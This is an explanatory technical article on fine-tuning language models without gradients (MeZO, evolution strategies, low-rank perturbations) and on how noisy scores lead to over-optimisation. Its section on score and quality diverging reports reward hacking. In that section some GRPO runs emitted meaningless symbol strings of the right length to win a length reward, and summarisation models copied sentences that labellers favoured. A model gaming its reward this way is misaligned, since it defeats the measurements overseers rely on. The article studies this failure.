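# Fine-tuning language models from noisy scores without gradients, and over-optimisation to measurement error

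## What does it mean to train a model on noisy scores?

Zeroth-order fine-tuning methods adapt a language model using only scores. A program changes the model's weights by small random amounts, an evaluator scores each changed model, and the program then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The scores usually contain some error because they come from a limited number of test questions, judges who disagree, or another model that makes mistakes. These errors can cancel out over many training steps, but they can also lead the model to score better without improving at the task, or even while getting worse at it. The outcome depends mostly on the kind of error in the scores, and less on the training method.

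### Weights, gradients and scores

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function, often billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the function on a text. To produce an answer, a program runs a forward pass, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

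Ordinary training starts from a loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the right text. The loss changes smoothly as the weights change, so each weight has a rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, starts at the loss and works backwards through the network's layers, using intermediate results stored during the forward pass. An optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

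Much of what people want from a model doesn't come with a differentiable loss. Instead, it is measured by a score, such as a person's rating of 7 out of 10, a mark from a second model acting as judge, a program's pass or fail on its tests, or 412 correct answers out of 800. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Its slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and backpropagation gives no useful gradient.

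The score is the number the evaluator returns, and true quality is what the score is meant to measure. Nobody observes true quality directly, so experiments use a held-out test or a stronger "gold" evaluator as a stand-in.

### Two ways to use a scalar reward

Training on a bare number does not by itself rule out backpropagation. Reinforcement learning does both. Take GRPO, a common method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. For each question the model produces a group of answers, 64 in that work, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) gives each one a number rᵢ. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

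Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

An answer therefore counts as good only relative to the other answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason for drawing so many samples per prompt. Leaving out some safeguards, the update is proportional to the sum of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(answerᵢ), where π is the probability the model gave to the answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The score enters only through the multiplier Aᵢ. GRPO computes the gradient by backpropagation from the model's own probabilities, which are smooth.

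So for GRPO the evaluator can be a complete black box, but the model can't.

A zeroth-order method trains a model without backpropagation. It adds a random perturbation of scale σ to the weights, runs the perturbed model forward, and records the score. Evolution strategies (ES), the zeroth-order methods most relevant here, do this for a population of N perturbed models, then update the weights using the sum of the perturbations, weighted by score. In the version that *DART-ES* (2026) describes, each model's score is its average reward over a batch of prompts. GRPO scores individual answers and uses backpropagation to find which weights made a good answer likely. ES scores a whole set of weights, so it doesn't identify which answers or weights were responsible for a high score.

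That sounds like a bad trade, and in steps it often is one.

### Why anyone would give up the gradient

The oldest practical reason to avoid backpropagation is memory. Backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass and the gradient, and the Adam optimiser also stores running averages based on past gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that this took up to 12 times as much memory as running the model. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, its zeroth-order method, MeZO, could train a 30-billion-parameter model, while backpropagation with Adam could train only a 2.7-billion-parameter one. *FZOO* (2025) similarly reports that backpropagation takes over 10 times the memory of inference, or 633 gigabytes for a 30-billion-parameter model.

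The 12-fold figure somewhat overstates MeZO's memory advantage. Malladi and colleagues compared it with a standard implementation of backpropagation and left out quantisation and gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. MeZO also needs far more steps. On a 13-billion-parameter model, they ran it for 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning, although each step was much quicker.

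Quantised models are also harder to train with gradients. Their weights are stored as coarse 4-bit or 8-bit numbers to save space, and backpropagation is error-prone at that precision, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *QuZO*. Their method uses only low-precision forward passes and cut memory by a factor of 2.94 on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with quantised training by gradients. *ZO-Act* (2026) leaves the 4-bit weights frozen and perturbs a small set of added variables. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), an 8-bit model with 7 billion parameters initially solved none of a set of unseen school maths problems, then solved progressively more as ES training went on.

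Sometimes the trainer has no access to gradients. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work that used evolutionary methods on proprietary models for this reason. But a customer who can't compute gradients usually can't edit the weights either, so such methods typically search for a better prompt or prefix instead of training the weights.

The last reason, which interests alignment researchers more than engineers, is that some scores belong to a whole model rather than to a single answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) wanted a model whose reports about its own knowledge match what it can answer. They asked the model a factual question in one context and, in a separate context, asked whether it knows the answer. They then scored the two responses together. A correct answer with a "yes"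 earns 2, a wrong answer with a "yes" earns 0, and the other two combinations earn 1 each. Park and colleagues argue that backpropagation cannot compute gradients across independent passes, so they use ES. This argument seems a little too strong, since a reinforcement-learning method could credit the joint score to both responses and backpropagate through each pass separately. But ES needs no such scheme for assigning credit. It can use any number computed from a model's behaviour, including statistics over hundreds of answers that are undefined for a single answer.

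Training a model directly on accuracy can work less well than training it on a smooth loss, because a count of right answers carries much less information than a probability does. When Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on accuracy, it reached 92.7% on a sentiment task, close to the 93.3% that MeZO got with the smooth loss. On a topic-classification task it reached only 68.6%, against 94.3% with the smooth loss, though that was still far above the 32% it scored before fine-tuning.

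### Where the error comes from

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 53%. If the model's tokens are picked at random, part of that score is luck in how it answered, because the same model can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) removes this source of noise with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so differences between scores come from the weights alone.

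A score also depends on which questions the model happens to get. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Greedy decoding doesn't reduce data noise, because a model that happens to get 100 easy prompts will look better than it is however it picks its tokens.

Disagreement between human judges also adds noise to the scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. The researchers, who shared an understanding of the task, agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. A reward model fitted to such choices learns any habits the labellers share, and makes further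 mistakes on texts unlike its training data.

What matters for training is how these errors behave when someone repeats the measurement. For any model,

score = true quality + persistent error + independent error

Independent error varies randomly from one measurement to the next. If its standard deviation is s, averaging m measurements reduces it to s/√m. Scoring randomly sampled answers produces this kind of error. Persistent error stays the same however often one repeats the measurement. For example, a fixed set of test prompts may happen to suit a particular model. Systematic error is persistent error that favours a recognisable feature, which a model can learn to produce. Ziegler and colleagues probably encountered it. Their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source article, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers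 suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. Hiring more labellers with the same habit would not have removed this error.

Which class an error belongs to depends more on the measuring procedure than on the error's source. If the trainer draws new prompts at every step, the error from the choice of prompts is independent between steps and tends to average out over a run. If the trainer uses the same prompts throughout, that error is persistent, and every step pushes the model towards those particular prompts. Similarly, raters' personal taste is mostly independent error when a new rater scores each answer, but it becomes persistent when one rater scores the whole run, and systematic if that rater favours something like length.

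Some error is hard to classify as either persistent or independent. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) plots a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku puzzles as its weights move along a random direction. The curve is jagged even with no randomness in the answers, at a scale much finer than the perturbations that ES uses. This error is persistent, because measuring the same point again would give the same value. But two neighbouring models get nearly unrelated amounts of it, so it acts like independent error across a population of random perturbations, and Dailey and colleagues treat it that way in their mathematics.

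### How large the error is

For accuracy, the size of the prompt luck is easy to work out. If a model would be right on a fraction p of all possible prompts, and the evaluator draws n of them at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 800 prompts it is about 1.8 points, a bit less than a threefold improvement for eight times the prompts. Reaching half a point would take 10,000 prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a figure of 4 points for a set of 164 questions.

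A model that scores 53% on 100 prompts is therefore hard to tell from one that scores 50% on a different 100. Training usually compares models on the same prompts, which reduces the noise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking differences question by question for this reason. Suppose two models are each right on half of 100 prompts and differ on only 10 of them. The standard error of the difference in their scores is then √(0.10/100), or about 3.2 points, compared with about 7.1 if each model had its own set of 100 prompts. Perturbed models are near-copies of one another, so much of the error from the choice of prompts is shared and cancels in the comparison, leaving only the error from the few prompts on which they differ.

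The simple formula also assumes that prompts are unrelated and that nothing else varies. In practice, the error seems to be larger than the formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### When the score and the quality part ways

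Over-optimisation is further training that raises the score while true quality falls. If the score rises but quality stays the same, the extra training is wasted, but it isn't over-optimisation. Detecting over-optimisation requires a second measurement, because the training score keeps rising.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a systematic error in it. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. Some GRPO runs produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which had the right length but no meaning. Over-optimisation can also happen without hacking, for instance when a model fits the quirks of a small prompt set and gets worse on other prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rule-based checks of the final answer for reasoning tasks and avoided neural reward models because it had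 found them open to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. A program that marks answers right or wrong in this way is called a verifier. Verifiers can also make mistakes, for example by failing a correct answer in the wrong format.

In best-of-N, the model produces N answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. Researchers like it as a test bed because changing N changes how strongly the selection favours high scores, including those that are high because of error.

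KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's distribution of answers from its starting point. Write π for the trained model's probability of an answer and ρ for the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/ρ) over answers that the trained model produces. It is zero if the distribution has not changed, and log 2, or about 0.69, if the trained model gives each of its answers twice the probability that the starting model gave. Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues did so partly to keep the model near the kind of text on which their reward model was valid, and *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard approach to limiting over-optimisation of a reward model. Researchers can also compute it for a model trained with ES, with or without a penalty, so it is one of the few measures that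 apply to both kinds of optimiser.

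## How can a model be updated without gradients?

The most direct way to find a gradient from scores is to change one weight slightly, note how far the score moves, put the weight back and repeat for the next one. A single update to a model with 7 billion weights would take at least 7 billion measurements. Zeroth-order methods instead change all the weights at once in a random direction and measure the slope of the score along that direction. One measurement gives very little information about any particular weight, but the errors for each weight cancel when averaged over many random directions.

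### The two-point estimate

James Spall introduced the standard form of this measurement in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Write θ for the model's weights, f(θ) for its score, and z for a list of independent random numbers, one per weight, with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator scores the model at θ + σz and again at θ − σz (many papers on two-point methods write μ or ε for σ). The estimate of the gradient is

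ĝ = z · [f(θ + σz) − f(θ − σz)] / (2σ)

The fraction is the slope of the score along z, and multiplying it by z gives a change for every weight. Each weight moves the way z moved it if the score rose along z, and the opposite way if the score fell.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, its quality is −(a − 1)² − b², and the evaluator makes no errors. Quality is highest at a = 1, b = 0. Training starts at (0, 0) with σ = 0.1.

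| z | Score at +σz | Score at −σz | Slope along z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −0.82 | −1.22 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (1, 1) | −0.82 | −1.22 | 2 | (2, 2) |

Both estimates have the correct component for a, but their components for b are wrong because b should not change. Their average is (2, 0), the true gradient at the starting point.

The same cancellation happens in general. If the true gradient is (g₁, g₂), the slope along z is roughly z₁g₁ + z₂g₂, so the estimate for the first weight is z₁²g₁ + z₁z₂g₂. The average of z₁² is 1, and the average of z₁z₂ is 0 because z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the estimate averages to g₁. The term z₁z₂g₂ is the error from using a single direction. A language model has billions of such terms for each weight, so a single estimate is mostly error.

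Spall's formula divides by each entry of z instead of multiplying by it. When the entries are 1 and −1, as in the example, the result is the same. Malladi and colleagues draw the entries from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which produces many values near zero. MeZO multiplies by the entries because dividing by values near zero would give very large estimates.

### Smoothing the score

Accuracy has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it isn't obvious that there is any gradient for the method to estimate. With Gaussian perturbations, the average of the estimates is the gradient of a different function, the smoothed score:

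F(θ) = average of f(θ + σz) over random z

F(θ) is the score that a randomly perturbed copy of the model gets on average. Its gradient is

∇F(θ) = average of f(θ + σz) · z/σ

No derivative of f appears in this formula, because moving θ changes which weights are likely to be sampled and leaves f unchanged. The perturbed weights are a random point x drawn from a Gaussian bell curve centred on θ. Moving θ slightly shifts the curve, which makes points on one side more likely and points on the other side less likely. The relative change in the probability density at x is (x − θ)/σ² per unit of movement, which equals z/σ. The average score therefore changes at a rate equal to the average of each score times z/σ. Since z and −z are equally likely, averaging this formula with the same formula for −z gives the two-point estimate. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) derives the same result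 from an identity that Charles Stein published in 1981.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly only when some weight w is above 0, and w is currently −0.1. A tiny change in w doesn't affect the accuracy. With σ = 0.1, however, about 16% of the perturbed models have w above 0 and answer correctly, so the smoothed accuracy is 0.16. This smoothed accuracy rises with w, so the method can estimate which way to move w. If w were −1, a perturbation would have to be ten standard deviations to reach the threshold. In practice none would be that large, and the method would get no signal from that question.

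This is one reason to use a large σ, but a large σ also averages in models that are far from the current one and may be much worse. This doesn't matter for a quadratic function like the one in the example, because the two-point difference gives the exact slope along z at any σ, as Kaya and Hashemi prove. In the example, σ = 1 gives the same two estimates as σ = 0.1. Language models are not quadratic over such distances. When Kaya and Hashemi raised σ from 0.001 to 0.004 in ES training of models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the mean reward fell by 70 to 100%.

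### MeZO and the seed trick

The list z is as long as the list of weights, so a program that stores it needs twice the memory of inference. MeZO avoids this by storing the random number generator's seed, a single number, instead of z. A generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program can regenerate z whenever it needs it.

Each MeZO step uses z four times. The program adds σz to the weights and measures the loss on a batch of examples. It subtracts 2σz and measures the loss on the same batch again, then adds σz to restore the weights. It then regenerates z once more and changes each weight by the learning rate times the measured slope times that weight's entry in z. The program never holds all of z in memory. To save time, it can perturb a matrix of weights at once. This needs only enough extra memory for the largest matrix, which is 0.86 gigabytes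 in a 66-billion-parameter model.

The trick also greatly reduces the space needed to store a finished run. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the trained one from the initial seed and the slope measured at each step, without the training data or any forward passes. The seed and slopes for 20,000 steps take up less than 0.1 megabytes. By comparison, LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, needs 38 megabytes for the same model.

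How closely MeZO matches ordinary fine-tuning depends a lot on the task. On OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, the best MeZO variant came within one percentage point of fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, MeZO with all weights trained scored 84.7, against 84.9 for fine-tuning. On CB, where the model judges whether a text supports a claim, MeZO reached 67.9%, against 83.9% for fine-tuning.

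These results used the smooth loss as the signal. They also relied on prompts that phrase each task as ordinary text, and MeZO failed without such prompts in Malladi and colleagues' preliminary tests. MeZO seems to work best when the pre-trained model is already close to doing the task.

### Evolution strategies step by step

MeZO normally tries one direction per step. Malladi and colleagues briefly tested averaging several and found that, for the same number of forward passes, one was most efficient. Evolution strategies spend their evaluations differently, on many directions per step and far fewer steps. The version that Qiu and colleagues used for language models in 2025 works as follows:

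1. The program draws N random seeds and shares them among parallel processes, each with its own copy of the model.
2. For each seed, a process regenerates the perturbation zₙ one layer at a time and adds σzₙ to the weights.
3. The perturbed model answers the prompts with greedy decoding, and the evaluator returns its reward Rₙ.
4. The process regenerates zₙ and subtracts σzₙ to restore the weights.
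5. When all N rewards are in, the program subtracts their mean from each one and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group of answers. The result is the z-score cₙ.
6. It regenerates every perturbation a last time and updates the weights: θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ cₙzₙ.

α is the learning rate, which absorbs the factor 1/σ from the smoothing formula. The update moves the weights towards perturbed models that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The processes only need to exchange seeds and rewards, so the method is easy to run on many machines. With N = 30, it raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The reinforcement-learning runs in the same comparison scored lower.

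In the two-weight example, let N = 4 and the perturbations be the four combinations of 1 and −1. The two with a positive first entry score −0.82 and the other two score −1.22. The mean is −1.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the z-scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the update is α · (1, 0). This points the right way, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. If training had already reached a = 0.99, the true gradient would be 100 times smaller, yet the z-scores would again be 1 and −1 and the step just as long. The learning rate α therefore has to be lowered to shorten the steps near the optimum, whereas in ordinary training they shorten as the gradient shrinks.

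Standardising seems to have little effect on the direction of the update. Kaya and Hashemi compared average updates with and without standardising on blocks of weights from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 128 directions. The cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.9997, where 1 means the same direction.

### Rank weights and mirrored pairs

To keep their version simple, Qiu and colleagues left out several common additions, including rank weights and mirrored pairs. Rank weights replace z-scores with coefficients that depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose four perturbed models score 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.90. Their z-scores are about −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and 1.73, so the update moves toward the last model and away from the other three. Evenly spaced rank weights might be −0.50, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.50, and they would stay the same if the top score were 0.56 instead of 0.90.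 Rank weights therefore limit the effect of a single freak score, but they also discard the information that one model did far better than the rest, which is a loss if the 0.90 was genuine.

With mirrored pairs, the evaluator scores the models perturbed by z and by −z, and the program uses the difference between the two scores, as SPSA does. Like z-scores, this removes the prompt luck that all the perturbed models share, but it also removes effects that are specific to a direction and the same for both signs. In the two-weight example, z = (0, 2) and its mirror (0, −2) both score −1.04, because moving b either way from its best value lowers the score. The difference is zero, so the pair leaves b unchanged. In an unpaired population with a mean score of −1.02, (0, 2) would score below average and push b below 0. Over many random directions these pushes cancel, but in a population of 30 they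 add to the scatter.

The drawback of pairs is that each direction costs two evaluations, so the same budget covers half as many directions.

### Low-rank perturbations

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Perturbing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix normally takes 16.8 million random numbers, one for each entry. A rank-one perturbation takes only 8,192, half in a column a and half in a row b, and each of its entries is the product of one number from a and one from b. Adding r rank-one perturbations gives a perturbation of rank r. Two groups of researchers adopted low-rank perturbations for different reasons.

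Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures*, wanted perturbations that look more like real gradients. They computed the gradient of a 1.3-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning and found that each gradient matrix had effectively low rank, because a few patterns accounted for most of it, whereas a random Gaussian matrix has nearly full rank. Their method, LOZO, perturbs each matrix by a product UVᵀ of two thin random matrices and otherwise uses the two-point formula. It draws a new U at every step but keeps the same V for several steps, so the changes over that period add up within one low-rank subspace instead of being scattered across many. The thin matrices also allow momentum's running average of past updates to take less memory than the model.

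An independent comparison in *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that LOZO helps somewhat. Across four models and seven tasks, LOZO was more accurate than MeZO in 16 of the 28 cases, less accurate in 9 and equally accurate in 3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 83% with LOZO and 78% with MeZO on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, LOZO did worse than MeZO on three tasks and better on two.

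EGGROLL, which *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduced, uses low-rank perturbations for speed. In ordinary ES, each member of the population has its own full set of changed weights, and moving those numbers through a GPU takes a lot of time. With a rank-one perturbation, multiplying the changed matrix by an input x splits into two parts:

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

All members share the matrix W, and each needs only a small correction, because bᵀx is a single number. A GPU can therefore evaluate a very large population almost as fast as it runs the unmodified model.

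A product of two Gaussian lists is not itself Gaussian, so the bell-curve argument no longer holds exactly. Kaya and Hashemi show that the average EGGROLL update can differ from the gradient of the smoothed score. They construct a function of four weights on which rank-one updates drift away from a local maximum, though this example uses σ = 1, a thousand times the scale in their language-model runs that used rewards. On quadratic functions the average update is exact at every rank, and in general the leading error specific to low rank is proportional to σ²/r.

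Low rank also adds very little scatter. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, and a score that is locally a straight line, the expected squared error of an estimate from N mirrored pairs is

(1/N) · [mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] · |g|²

where |g| is the length of the true gradient. The last term in the brackets is the cost of low rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank one, it raises the error by only 0.098%. Their experiments agree that rank hardly matters. Going from rank 1 to rank 8 brought no reproducible gain in reward on Countdown or on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and made each step 12 to 25% slower. The fourfold increase in σ did far more damage than any change of rank.

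### Choosing where to perturb

Some weights affect the score much more than others, so perturbing them all equally wastes effort. *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang, 2026) finds the sensitive weights from scores alone by keeping a running record for each weight of how large the measured slope was when that weight was perturbed. A slope Δ along a perturbation v adds a share of Δ² to each weight's record, in proportion to that weight's vᵢ². Weights that are often involved in large changes in the loss therefore build up high values. *CurvZO* calls this record a curvature score, though it tracks the squared gradient, a common stand-in for curvature in language models.

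CurvZO then perturbs only some weights at each step, picking weight i with probability πᵢ proportional to the square root of that weight's record. If it picks a weight a quarter of the time, it multiplies that weight's estimate by 4, so the average update stays correct. The square root comes from minimising an upper bound on the scatter. This bound is proportional to the sum of Fᵢ/πᵢ, where Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of weight i. For example, if two weights have F₁ = 9 and F₂ = 1, and CurvZO perturbs one weight per step on average, equal probabilities give a sum of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. The square-root rule gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which reduce the sum to 16.

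The record is a crude measure. A single slope reflects all the perturbed weights together, so each weight's share includes a large contribution from the others. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the unsmoothed record also rises with πᵢ, so a weight can score higher partly because the program has picked it more often. They considered a version without the shared contribution, but it had much higher variance. In their experiments, they kept one record per weight matrix or other tensor rather than one per weight, which also keeps memory use negligible.

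On a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, CurvZO averaged 66.8% over eight tasks, compared with 64.2% for MeZO and 72.2% for full fine-tuning with backpropagation. CurvZO thus closed about a third of the accuracy gap between MeZO and full fine-tuning. Both zeroth-order methods used 5.91 gigabytes of memory, while full fine-tuning used at least 42.9.

Zhang and colleagues' ZO Fine-tuner perturbs every weight, but it uses a learned program instead of a formula to set a separate perturbation scale for each block of weights. Each block has a very small neural network that sets the scale from the mean and variance of the block's weights, its previous scale and the last two losses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 291 such blocks. The program then rescales all the perturbations together to keep their total size fixed, so the networks control only the blocks' relative scales.

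Unlike CurvZO, this method doesn't correct for the unequal treatment. The perturbation enters the formula twice, through the measured slope and through the multiplication by z, so a block perturbed at twice the scale takes steps four times as large on average. The networks therefore set a learning rate for each block as well as the scale of its perturbation.

Training these networks needs backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary gradient training on COPA, a small dataset about causes and effects, and at each point adjusted the networks so that a single zeroth-order step would lower the loss as much as possible. They did this once per base model and reused the networks on other tasks. Someone who can't run backpropagation would need the model's developer to supply them. After that, the method uses little memory. On the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, it peaked at 62 gigabytes, compared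 with 61 for MeZO and 312 for Adam. When they used the method to train the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths data, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.9% to 85.6%, while MeZO reached 81.4%. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, a harder set, at 54.6% against 53.0%.

### Reducing the scatter

An update can also improve if the same perturbations yield a less variable estimate. EGGROLL's released code uses mirrored pairs, which Kaya and Hashemi replaced with a baseline. Their method, LOO-ROLL, evaluates each direction once and subtracts the average score of the rest of the population. It can therefore try twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations, which cut the estimate's squared error by 49 to 50% in tests on transformer blocks.

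When both methods got the same number of evaluations, halving the error made no clear difference to the results in 13 of 14 comparisons. The gains appeared when both methods ran for the same time and LOO-ROLL used the saved evaluations to make more updates. On MATH-500 with a 14-billion-parameter model, LOO-ROLL made about 523 updates in 29 hours and reached 52.8%, while EGGROLL made 200 and reached 44.7%. The comparison at equal evaluations may understate the benefit of halving the error, because Kaya and Hashemi kept EGGROLL's learning rate throughout, and a more precise estimate might have allowed larger steps.

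Part of the scatter comes from the choice of training examples in each batch. MeZO-SVRG, by Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, reduces this part. Every so often, the program estimates the gradient on the whole training set and stores both that estimate and the current weights, θ̄. On the steps in between, it uses

ĝ(θ, batch) − ĝ(θ̄, batch) + ĝ(θ̄, whole set)

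An unusual batch affects the first two terms similarly, so the subtraction removes most of the effect. The correction works less well as θ moves away from θ̄, so the program has to refresh the stored estimate regularly. When a full pass over a large dataset would take too long, Gautam and colleagues suggest using a batch of 512 or 1,024 examples instead.

MeZO-SVRG loses some of MeZO's memory advantage because it stores the old weights and the full estimate. In principle it needs room for three copies of the weights, but its measured memory use is less than three times MeZO's. With batches of 64 on RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model, it used 4.72 gigabytes, compared with 2.51 for MeZO and 18.55 for ordinary gradient descent.

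MeZO-SVRG improved on MeZO most where MeZO is weakest, on tasks without a helpful prompt. In that setting, MeZO's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task) was 56%, barely better than guessing. MeZO-SVRG reached 84% and gradient descent 96%. On a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, accuracy on the same task rose only from 74% to 77%, which could easily be luck with 256 test examples. MeZO-SVRG also doesn't remove the scatter from the random directions, which grows with the number of weights.

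## Why can a few dozen scores steer billions of parameters?

This scatter grows with the number of weights, so a model with 7 billion of them would need about 7 billion directions per update to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. Qiu and colleagues used 30, and their models improved a great deal. So few directions can work because an update that is almost entirely error can still do little harm, provided the score curves only slightly in most directions.

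### The classical bounds

Write d for the number of weights and g for the true gradient. Suppose that curvature is at most L in every direction, so that a step of length x loses at most ½Lx² compared with a straight-line prediction. A step of η times the exact gradient then gains at least

η|g|² − ½Lη²|g|²

The best choice is η = 1/L, which guarantees a gain of |g|²/(2L). An estimate from N random directions equals the true gradient on average, so the first term stays the same. But its average squared length is (N + d + 1)/N times that of the true gradient, so the second term grows by this factor. The best step and the guaranteed gain both shrink by the same factor. With d = 7 billion and N = 30, the guaranteed gain is about 233 million times smaller than with an exact gradient.

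Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny (2017) proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that on smooth convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, their method needs up to about d times as many steps as gradient descent. In *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015) studied methods that use T pairs of function values from randomly drawn data. The error shrinks like √(d/T), compared with √(1/T) for methods that use gradients, so the same accuracy takes d times as many queries. They also proved that no such method can do much better on the hardest problems. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, found a lower bound on the number of queries that also grows with d when each function value contains independent noise, even for strongly convex problems, which are the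 easiest kind for gradient methods.

These worst-case results cover all convex functions with a fixed bound on slope or curvature, including those in which all d directions matter equally. They also concern how close a method gets to the best possible value from an arbitrary start, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and can stop well short of the optimum. Success with N = 30 therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, but it means that language models have some helpful property that the worst-case functions lack.

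### Results with 30 perturbed models

Earlier work with ES used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train seven language models on the Countdown number puzzle, with a population of N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model. They compared ES with five reinforcement-learning runs per model, which used GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO, and the older method PPO. The table gives accuracy in percent on 2,000 test problems.

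| Model | Before training | GRPO, groups of 30 | Best of the five RL runs | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

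ES scored highest on every model, though its lead of 0.9 points on the smallest is only about one standard error of the test. All methods had the same budget of 3 million scored answers. For the PPO runs and the simpler GRPO runs, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty per model and kept the best. The stronger GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs used a production library, VERL, with its default settings for mathematics. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best VERL run scored 11 points higher than GRPO with groups of 30, so much of the apparent advantage of ES depends on which implementation it is compared with. More tuning might narrow the gap further.

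Two other results have no reinforcement-learning baseline. On 4 × 4 Sudoku, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 2.5% to 69.5% (66.5% in the paper's appendix). On ARC-AGI, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, a 14-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 29.5%. The low starting scores may understate what the models could already do. In the Sudoku example that Qiu and colleagues print, the original model copied the sample grid from the prompt as its answer, so some of the gain could come from learning to attempt the task properly.

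On school and competition mathematics, ES roughly matched reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES and compared it with published models on five benchmarks. One ES checkpoint averaged 48.3%, up from 26.5% before training, while the best published model, Oat-Zero, averaged 49.6%. They had no separate validation set and chose their checkpoints using the same benchmarks, which favours ES somewhat. *DART-ES* also lists 48.34% for standard ES, but this is probably not a replication, because it exactly matches that checkpoint's average. The modified version of ES in *DART-ES* reached 49.2%.

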